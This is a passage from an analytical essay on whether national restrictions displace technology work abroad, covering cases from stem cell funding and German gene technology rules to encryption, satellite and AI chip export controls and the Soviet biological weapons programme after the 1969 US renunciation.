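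The policy had a clearer effect on the work it was aimed at, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite research by Moon and Cho showing that American scientists did relatively less of this work after 2001 and scientists in flexible countries did relatively more, especially from 2002 to 2005. This work made up less than a tenth of the field's papers, so a shift abroad hardly changed the totals. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in which scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them an opportunity, so some of their countries' investment was probably displacement.

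Evidence that the scientists themselves left is weak. Aaron Levine's survey, excerpted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that heads of American stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other biomedical laboratory heads to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. But BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes the survey's warning that it recorded too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and adds that receiving an offer does not mean a scientist moved. The addresses on scientists' papers show at most a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, too small to distinguish from chance.

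Scientists could also find more favorable policies without leaving the United States. In 2004 California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research. In Levine's survey, California accounted for nearly 34% of the job offers to stem cell scientists but only 11% of those to other biomedical researchers. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem cell scientists preferred to work. Publications rose steeply after about 2007 in the states that funded the research early and declined in states that never funded it. This resembles the competition Wilson found between states, and it probably kept some work from going abroad.

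### Hoechst's insulin plant

West Germany restricted genetic engineering for a time without passing a law against it. In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst planned to make human insulin with genetically altered bacteria, and had expected to reach full production by the middle of the decade. But the country had no binding rules for biotechnology plants, as The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* explains, so each stage of the $40 million project was open to dispute. Officials approved the second stage, then reversed themselves after several hundred citizens objected.

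In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. It ruled that nobody could build such a plant until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. Parliament passed a genetic engineering law the next year. Hoechst then waited more than two years for a permit under the new rules and received it in 1994, by which time the plant was expected to cost $66.8 million, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994).

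Hoechst lost about a decade, but it still built the plant in Germany. Its successor, Sanofi, makes insulin in Frankfurt today. Hoechst already had a large site and a workforce there. It could also expect the legal gap to close eventually, which made waiting more attractive than it would have been under a permanent ban.

German patients did not have to wait for the plant to get genetically engineered insulin. Ulrich Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, reports that by early 1993 Germany had approved 176 genetically engineered medicines, counting each dose and form separately, and that 60 of them were insulin. Most of the 176 came from foreign companies or were distributed or made under licence by German ones. Foreign factories probably supplied some insulin that the German plant would otherwise have made. But the court's ruling mostly did not cause those factories to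 be built abroad, since the American company Eli Lilly had been selling genetically engineered insulin since 1982, well before the ruling.

German companies were also investing heavily in American biotechnology. Dolata asks whether this was the normal strategy of companies that operated worldwide rather than flight from Germany's rules, as many Germans believed. His evidence gives good reason to think that much of it was normal strategy. New American firms had led the commercial use of gene technology since the mid-1970s, and large established companies in Europe, Japan and North America all entered late. A German company that wanted to catch up had to go where the expertise was, regardless of the law in Hesse.

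Companies under the same German rules also made different choices. BASF built up its own research in the United States, while Boehringer Mannheim concentrated on Germany. It could hardly have done so if the rules had made research there unworkable. The rules may still have tipped some decisions, but far fewer than the number of American laboratories with German owners.

### Fertility treatment and embryo editing across borders

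Fertility clinics can avoid a national ban more easily than drug companies can, because their patients can travel. In 2016 a boy was born after mitochondrial replacement. His mother's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a usually fatal disease. Two of her children had already died. A team led by John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, moved the nuclear genetic material from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilised the donor's egg.

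Since late 2015, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, so Zhang could not legally run one in the United States. His team made the embryo in New York and went to Mexico only for the final step, transferring it to the mother. For this family, the restriction only moved the procedure abroad, where the same doctors carried it out. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique, which made it harder for him to turn a single case into a business.

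The episode is also relevant to the fear that displaced work is less careful. The parents declined further testing of the boy's mitochondria unless he had a medical need for it, so doctors lost much of what they could have learned from the first case. Britain had legalised the procedure in 2015 and required a licence for each patient. Doctors there reported the first eight births only in 2025. The British programme is parallel development, because its supporters had been working towards legalisation long before the American restriction.

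Companies that want to edit the genes of embryos have also begun looking for countries that allow it. The American restriction on modified embryos applies to them too, and many other countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, as they do human reproductive cloning. Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced about $30 million in funding in 2025, reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. It said it would first study whether editing could be safe. Looking for a permissive country suggests that a company intends to move, but the work has not moved until the company starts editing embryos there.

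If editing becomes reliable, the rate could rise quickly. A government can block a company from importing a drug, but no government is likely to turn away a child whose parents travelled abroad for treatment. The American ban therefore gives the United States little of the leverage its large market usually provides. The small number of qualified embryologists and the potential damage to investors' reputations are more likely than the ban to hold companies back, at least at first.

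### Funding limits on risky pathogen research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a broader pause until officials could write a stricter policy, and ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and Iran.

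Nobody appears to have measured whether either set of limits moved work abroad or ended it. The first pause affected only about twenty projects, and officials later exempted several of them, so there would be little data for a comparison like the one by Furman and colleagues. Researchers would instead have to find out whether each project's leader stopped, waited, changed the experiment or found foreign funding.

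Two well-known projects suggest that researchers commonly waited for the pause to end. After it ended, officials approved new influenza experiments by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam. Fouchier was already in the Netherlands, but American money supported his work. An American funding limit can therefore stop research in another country, which a limit that covered only domestic laboratories would not do.

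This could make the displacement rate negative. Suppose a funding limit stops ten projects in the United States and three that the American government pays for abroad, while one of the ten American teams finds a foreign sponsor. Work abroad falls by two projects, so the displacement rate is −2/10, or −0.2. Whether the real rate is below zero depends on how many foreign governments would fund the same experiments, which nobody seems to know either.

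Large-scale movement is unlikely in the short run because the research requires secure laboratories that take years to build and a foreign government willing to accept the risk of an accident. No patients are waiting to buy the result, and private companies have little reason to pay for it. If the limits that began in 2025 last, they could displace more work than the first pause did, because other governments would have more time to build laboratories and recruit staff.

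### Ranking the cases by displacement rate

Only the first rate in this table is an estimate from data. The others are judgements, and the order of the last three could easily be wrong.

| Case | Likely displacement rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State research tax credits | About 1 | Companies can shift budgets within one country |
| Bitcoin mining | High, but probably below 1 | Other miners earn more when one country stops |
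| Mitochondrial replacement | High for patients who can travel, unknown overall | Only one step has to take place abroad |
| Stem cell funding limits | Low to moderate | American donors and states replaced much of the money |
| German gene technology rules | Low for Hoechst's plant, unknown for research | The company waited and built at home |
| Pathogen research funding limits | Unknown, possibly negative | Few sponsors, and American money also supports foreign work |

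Embryo editing is not yet ranked, but it would probably rank close to mitochondrial replacement if a country welcomed it.

The cases near the top involve work that someone will pay for wherever it happens. A bitcoin miner gets the same coins in Texas as in Sichuan, and a company can sell an invention in California that its engineers made in Nevada. Stem cell and pathogen researchers depend on sponsors, so their work moves only if a foreign sponsor will fund it, and a sponsor at home may make the move unnecessary. The cost of moving also matters but doesn't explain the whole order. Hoechst could have afforded a factory abroad, but it had good reason to expect that German law would eventually permit its plant. Zhang had no such prospect in the United States, and he needed only a clinic in Mexico for a single step.

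## How countries denied a technology build their own

Hoechst and China's bitcoin miners were responding to restrictions on their own work. When a government denies a technology to a rival, displacement means that the rival builds its own factories and laboratories because it can no longer import the technology. British industrialists expected this when they opposed their country's bans on exporting machinery.

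*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) examines nuclear, space, defence and computing cases and concludes that the success of denial depends on several conditions that rarely occur together. The most important is probably how long the rival needs to find or build a substitute.

### When an export ban pays

A company that can buy a good foreign machine has little reason to try a worse domestic one. An export ban, or the threat of one, makes depending on the foreign supplier more expensive. Suppose a sudden loss of supply would cost a company $100 million. If the annual chance of a cut-off rises from 1% to 20%, the average cost of that dependence rises from $1 million to $20 million a year, which may be enough to justify paying a local supplier.

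The ban also gives local suppliers customers they could not have won in open competition. Suppose a local machine costs 40% more than the imported one, and the maker's cost per machine falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. The maker has to nearly triple its total output to match the import price. Few customers will pay the higher price while imports are available, but after a ban they have no alternative. Governments also find it easier to justify subsidies for an inferior product once a foreign power has shown that it will cut off the better one.

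Denial can still succeed if it withholds a critical input for longer than the rival can wait. The rival may run out of money or finish its substitute after the technology has stopped mattering.

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on what the exporting country gives up. Suppose its companies make $500 million a year in profit from selling a machine to a rival, and would keep that customer for fifteen years without a ban. Under a ban, the rival builds its own machine in eight years and doesn't return to foreign suppliers once its factories work. The companies therefore lose all fifteen years of profit, or $7.5 billion. The ban is worthwhile only if each of the eight years the rival goes without the machine is worth more than about $940 million to the exporting country.

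If v is the value of each year of denial, T the number of years the rival goes without, π the yearly profit and N the number of years of lost sales, the ban pays when

vT > πN

If the rival needs only two years to build the machine, each year of denial must be worth $3.75 billion to justify the ban. If another country will sell it the same machine immediately, T is zero and the ban can't be worth its cost, however dangerous the machine is. The formula leaves out the exporter's loss of future leverage over a rival that has become self-sufficient, and the research that the lost profits would have funded.

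One Cold War sale shows how large v can be. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company helped the Soviet Union obtain machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Takshashila Institution (2026) reports that the sale was worth $17 million, that the range at which Americans could detect Soviet submarines fell from a hundred miles to about five, and that the US Department of Defense estimated the cost of compensating at $30 billion. The machines were probably responsible for only part of that cost, because the Soviet navy had introduced quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. But even 1% of $30 billion is $300 million, far more than the sellers could have earned.

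### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for 1990s computers to search, while a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Before 1996 the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved authority over non-military products to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export software with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to add features that would let the authorities recover the keys.

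The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls on cryptography could still be very effective. A core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, and most of the countries learning to make advanced products shared American security concerns. But a foreign programmer needed only a computer and a published encryption method, and Swiss researchers had already developed one with a 128-bit key.

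*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted the encryption products available outside the United States and compared the result with an earlier survey. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) tried to repeat the count long after the United States had relaxed its export rules.

| Date of survey | Foreign products | American products | Countries |
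|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29, plus the United States |
| May 1999 | 805 | Not fully recounted | 35, plus the United States |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 55, including the United States |

Britain led the foreign producers in 1999 with 139 encryption products, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 foreign products used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. Foreign buyers could therefore get strong encryption without American permission.

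These counts do not show that the controls caused foreign companies to develop the products, because the internet's rapid growth was creating demand everywhere. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, also paid for part of the 1999 survey. The foreign share of products was 41% in 1997 and 63% in 2016, about sixteen years after the strict controls ended. The surveys used different methods and neither was complete, but the comparison suggests that foreign companies did not need American restrictions to grow.

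The German company Brokat is better evidence of displacement. A US government advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, reported that Brokat had entered the internet banking market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market. Some foreign companies also used the American rules in their advertising, warning customers about red tape and weak exported products.

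The banks' difficulty shows that the controls had some effect. Most people used whatever came with their browser, so limiting a few American companies could keep strong encryption from them for a while. Schneier and colleagues similarly argue that if laws required backdoors (hidden ways for the authorities to read encrypted data), capable criminals would switch to foreign products while ordinary users would keep the weakened ones. In the formula, T was close to zero for the people the government most wanted to monitor and longer for everyone else.

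In September 1999 the United States conceded that its encryption export rules were out of step with the global market, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. It relaxed the rules substantially in January 2000.

### Satellite exports after 1999

Foreign companies found it harder to replace American suppliers of commercial satellites than to write encryption software, because satellites require specialised factories and years of testing. The United States had regulated satellites as weapons for most of the time since 1976, but moved them to looser commercial rules in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and American companies helped investigate. Congress feared that their advice had improved Chinese missiles, and in 1998 it passed a law that put satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms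 Regulations (ITAR) from 1999.

American companies then lost market share. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used several measures, including one for geostationary satellites, the large and expensive kind that stay above a fixed point on Earth.

| American share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
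| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The "before" period is 1996–1998 for revenue and 1994–1998 for launches. Two large American networks of low-orbit satellites inflated the second row's figures for the years before 2002, so the smaller decline in the last row is a better guide to whether American manufacturers had become less competitive.

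Other sources give much larger falls. The Space Review reported a drop from 83% to 50% in 2006, but did not blame it entirely on the rules. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the American share of sales at 75% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. According to Issue Number One, the association's members said the regulations cost them $20.8 billion a year. That is about twice the average yearly world spending on making satellites from 2002 to 2006, so it must include much more than lost satellite sales. The government rejected fewer than 1% of licence applications, but companies in the Air Force study reported losing $2.35 billion over four years, mainly because licences took so long.

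European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts. One European device that finds a spacecraft's orientation from the stars was redesigned to use French components instead of American ones. Young (2009), who co-chaired an expert group on space exports, told Congress that foreign space programmes would have expanded eventually, but that American controls had made them expand sooner. He gave India as an example.

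Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the case against the rules rests on a badly chosen period. The American share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before the United States loosened the ITAR rules on satellites. Several American satellite businesses had also collapsed when the technology boom ended in the early 2000s. By 2013 the main European supplier had abandoned its ITAR-free satellites, and American investigators found that its most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along.

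The delay between ordering and launching a satellite strengthens Hoffner's argument. The revenue figures count a satellite in the year it is launched, often three or more years after it was ordered. Most satellites launched from 1999 to 2001 were therefore ordered before the new rules took effect, so the rules explain little of the first fall, from 63% to 52%. The rules could explain more of the second fall, but the end of the technology boom affected the same orders.

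The rules may have done harm despite the recovery, because the American share might have been higher without them. The Air Force study found that they burdened smaller suppliers most, and a national market share can hide those suppliers' problems. The rules probably moved some component work to Europe and accelerated a few foreign programmes without permanently displacing the American industry.

The security benefit also seems small for ordinary satellites. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating them as munitions did not protect national security effectively, partly because countries could buy equivalents elsewhere. It still favoured some controls, since even an ordinary satellite could give an inexperienced country useful military communications. Hoffner calls for research into how much the rules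 slowed China, the rival that had prompted the law.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

The United States could not keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc if its allies would sell it. In 1949 Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what none of them would export. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The Insider reports that Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland also cooperated.

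No treaty bound the members. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States tried to control what foreign buyers did with its products, and companies elsewhere wanted access to a large market. Smugglers supplied the Soviet bloc with mainframes and even supercomputers. Early export control lists covered goods of little strategic value, such as typewriters.

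The controls did not stop the Soviet Union from making computers. Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that it had built working machines by the early 1950s, when only a few other countries had. But in the late 1970s, when the American government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer, Time reported that Soviet computing was three to ten years behind and not catching up. Asia Times cites estimates that the lag in electronics was seven years or more by the mid-1980s, despite heavy spending and spying.

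The Soviet Union therefore had the protected market and state funding that are supposed to make denial fail. These were not enough, partly because its engineers were copying a technology that kept improving. If copying a machine takes seven years and Western machines double in speed every two years, the finished copy is about eleven times slower than the newest Western machine.

Central planning also slowed the Soviet computer industry, so export controls don't account for the whole lag. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. China is a rough comparison because, according to a Hoover Institution study, the United States opened access to advanced products for China while keeping strict controls on the Soviet Union. China did not catch up in computing during those years either, so access alone would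 probably not have closed the Soviet gap. CoCom most plausibly added a few years to a lag that would have existed anyway. It ended in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its main target.

### Nuclear supply controls

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations and, to higher levels, for weapons. Unlike computers, they have changed little in basic design since they were developed in the 1960s, so a country that starts late does not have to catch up with technology that keeps improving.

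Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He found that 14 had succeeded with very limited technical and human resources, similar to those many developing countries now have. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concludes that lack of access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. As ordinary engineering improves, countries need less time to build the technology themselves, so the same export ban achieves less each decade. Kemp recommends paying more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons.

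The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, however, argues that supply controls have caused long delays in nuclear programmes. According to MIT News, Kemp's histories show that existing controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. The two positions can be reconciled, because a control that fails to stop a programme can still delay it by forcing the country to replace foreign parts one at a time.

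Iran's and Libya's programmes fit Koch's argument. Iran began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s but did not announce its first successful enrichment until 2006. Libya bought designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. Supply controls can't explain all of the delay, since Iran spent much of the 1980s at war and Libya had few trained engineers. Pakistan, where Khan worked, obtained many of its parts from European companies despite the controls.

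Kemp's evidence also comes from countries that built centrifuges, which leaves out any government that considered the difficulty and never started. It strongly suggests that controls cannot permanently stop a determined country from enriching uranium, but it is much weaker evidence that they gain no time. A government that wants the weapon may lose power during a delay of several years.

### Advanced chips for China since 2022

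In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip restrictions give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from the American company Nvidia, but the equipment restrictions make it harder to supply those customers.

The equipment ban relies on a much better chokepoint than encryption controls had. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government was already keeping them from China before 2022. Chinese companies can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips.

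The rules for finished chips have changed several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to more countries |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide framework for chips and advanced AI models |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, Nvidia's newer chip for China |
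| May 2025 | It withdraws the Biden framework |
| July 2025 | It says it will license H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |

The permission for the H200 did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Allowing some sales gives Chinese developers more computing power but takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers. The restrictions are also expensive for the exporter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that they would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

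By the summer of 2026 the United States had also applied export controls to AI models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a government letter requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from this requirement for the more specialised model, and international access to the more widely used one resumed on 1 July. The interruption was short, but it gave customers in friendly countries a reason to worry about relying on American suppliers.

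Chinese developers have found legal and illegal ways around the chip rules. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that better methods let them do more with chips just below the legal limit, which leads Washington to lower the limit, and the cycle repeats. Smugglers have also sent banned chips to China through other countries, and American prosecutors have brought several cases. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that the United States extended its restrictions to places where it saw a risk of chips being diverted. As with British textile machines, nobody can be sure how many chips got through.

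China has spent heavily on its own chips, though not all of this spending is a response to American export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and was already trying to reduce imports. In May 2024 it created a third fund worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The controls very likely increased this spending and made Chinese companies more willing to use local products. *Whack-a-Chip* reported in 2024 that Huawei's production of AI chips was accelerating despite high costs and many defective chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. A government that fears another cut-off may keep protecting its local suppliers after the exporter eases its restrictions.

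Researchers disagree about the overall effect of the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. It also cites another study from the same think tank, which warns that Chinese companies are redesigning their products to avoid American parts and that lost sales leave American firms with less money for research. A Brookings commentary argues that scarcity may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. But those engineers could do still more with more chips, so their efficiency doesn't show that the controls were useless.

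A simple calculation shows how long the controls might delay a developer. Suppose they make computing power four times as expensive in China, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy a quarter as much. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, the developer achieves that result two years later than it would have without the controls. The lag stays at two years as long as the price difference lasts. But if the Chinese government quadruples the developer's budget, the lag disappears and the controls have only made the work more expensive.

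The actual price difference is hard to observe from outside, and it changes with each smuggled shipment and each revision of the rules. The equipment controls are more likely than the chip controls to cause a lasting delay, because a machine the size of a bus is harder to smuggle than a box of chips, and ASML's engineers have to install and maintain it. If China learns to build these machines itself, the United States will lose its strongest means of slowing Chinese chipmaking, and ASML may have a new competitor.

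## How one state's renunciation can leave a rival's programme running

Unlike an export control, giving up a weapon takes nothing away from a rival, so the country that gives it up has to hope that the rival stops too. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. About two years later the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme, which then ran for about two decades, for most of that time in breach of a treaty the country had signed. Bill Joy took the American decision as his model for giving up dangerous technologies, so the Soviet response is an important test of his argument.

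### The American exit and the Soviet expansion

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the US programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The United States destroyed its stocks but continued research on defences, and Nixon's decision memorandum also allowed research into offensive methods where defence required it.

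Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union first opposed and then accepted in 1971. Leitenberg testified to Congress that American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons.

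| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | The Soviet government secretly orders a biological weapons programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the American programme |
| End of 1971 | The Soviet leadership approves a massive expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| March 1975 | The convention enters into force |
| April 1979 | Anthrax from a military site kills people in Sverdlovsk |
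| October 1989 | A Soviet institute director defects to Britain |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits that the programme existed |

The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran some of them, and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran others. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

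Western governments suspected a violation after the Sverdlovsk accident, which killed at least 68 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik supplied much better evidence ten years later. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist David E. Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet documents on what followed. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May 1990, and Soviet officials decided to keep lying. Western experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 left more suspicious than when they arrived.

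After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. Russian officials have since returned to claiming that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

### Whether the Soviet programme would have grown anyway

The Soviet Union started its programme without an American example to follow. Leitenberg points out that no other country had such a programme in 1928. But by the late 1960s the work had stalled, and one of its scientists later said that military commanders had considered ending it. The old programme's momentum alone therefore does not explain its later expansion.

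Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives a biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, much of the credit for persuading Soviet leaders to fund genetic engineering for weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he got it by promising weapons. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Almost all the former weapons scientists agreed that he was the most influential advocate. His main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing weapons programme, who had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

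Neither man needed the United States to stop. Genetic engineering would have become available at about the same time either way, and Ovchinnikov was warning that the Americans would use it for weapons. If the American programme had still been running, he could have pointed to a real rival instead of an alleged one. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet sceptics, because the Americans had concluded that the weapons lacked military usefulness. If so, the renunciation made the expansion of the Soviet programme less likely but did not prevent it.

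The best argument for displacement is that the American exit gave the Soviet Union a chance at an advantage nobody could match. Soviet planners valued surprise, and a secret weapon would have been more valuable if the other side had none. But they could only have acted on this reasoning if they believed the Americans had really stopped.

### Soviet disbelief and the American deception

Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons, or at least their superiors told them not to. Former scientists recalled compulsory briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing these weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. They were often told that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

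The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year. Garthoff asks in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

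It is unclear how much damage the deception did. The same book, quoted in the Bangor Daily News, says that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. These statements could both be true if the deception expanded the anthrax work within a programme that was going ahead anyway.

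He based his conclusion on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee documents that do not mention the deception. That omission is weak evidence, because the documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. The records from the time of the decision remain closed.

Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own sources that the American programme had ended, but may not have told every decision-maker. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals obtain money. Smirnov had more to gain if people believed the American programme continued in secret than if they knew it had closed.

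Disbelief explains why the renunciation failed to bring Soviet restraint, but if disbelief led the Soviets to expand their programme, that expansion was not displacement. A leader who thought the American programme was still running would have acted much as he would have if it were. If the double agent's messages led to extra anthrax work, the deception caused that work, and Nixon could have renounced the weapons without the deception.

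### What a treaty without inspection changed

A country that suspects a violation of the convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In August 1971, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion, the two governments had submitted identical drafts that did not provide for inspections. So when Soviet leaders made that decision, they knew they could probably sign the treaty and cheat.

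Inspections might have made the programme much harder to hide. Suppose a secret programme has a 2% chance of exposure each year without inspections. Its chance of staying hidden for the 17 years from 1972 to 1989 is then about 71%. If inspections raise the yearly chance of exposure to 20%, the chance of staying hidden that long falls to about 2%. The actual chance of exposure without inspections was probably low, because American intelligence on the programme during the 1970s was, according to the 2012 history, "meager and often of dubious value".

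The ease of cheating helps explain why Soviet leaders both signed the treaty and broke it, but not why they wanted the weapons. If the treaty had provided for inspections, they might have refused to sign and expanded the programme anyway. The convention would then have misled other countries less, but the American and British governments would have had no treaty to invoke in 1990.

The evidence suggests a displacement rate near zero. Most of the Soviet programme's expansion looks like parallel development, driven by new science and ambitious advocates. The estimate is uncertain because Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not fully establish why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons, even after interviewing about a dozen of the programme's former scientists.

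The renunciation may have unintentionally helped the Soviet programme, because the United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s and Soviet weapons designers appear to have used them. But the United States had also published useful information while its programme was running. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something that could already be seen in the American programme before 1969. This supports Joy's point that a leader's work can arm its rivals, and the renunciation could not undo what Soviet scientists had already learned.

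### What the United States lost by stopping

The historian of science Susan Wright describes Nixon's decision as partly a compromise that gave up the least militarily useful weapons while keeping herbicides and tear gas available for Vietnam. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still threaten severe retaliation for a biological attack. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in the Cold War. Its delivery systems could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, though Europe and China were more exposed.

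A continuing American offensive programme might have given defenders a better idea of what a rival could do. That would have been valuable because, in Zilinskas's judgement, NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. But defensive research could provide some of the same knowledge, and the offensive programme had not revealed what the Soviet Union was doing. American intelligence on Soviet work was already thin before 1972, while the United States still had biological weapons or was only just destroying them.

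The Soviet Union took advantage of American trust, as the pessimists say, but it doesn't follow that the United States would have been safer if it had continued its own programme. It would have had a larger arsenal that it was unlikely to use, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have had a stronger case for the Soviet one. Drexler's warning about falling behind applies poorly here, because the United States had another deterrent and never suffered an attack.

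### The attempt to keep fission results secret

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep knowledge from Nazi Germany without stopping their own research. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction by splitting more nuclei, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February Leo Szilard wrote from New York to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie about this danger and raised the possibility of withholding results.

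Joliot-Curie's team published evidence of the extra neutrons in March. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found them too, and they asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Several British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie refused in April, partly because American press reports had already described similar results. The Columbia papers then appeared, and the French team published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission on 22 April.

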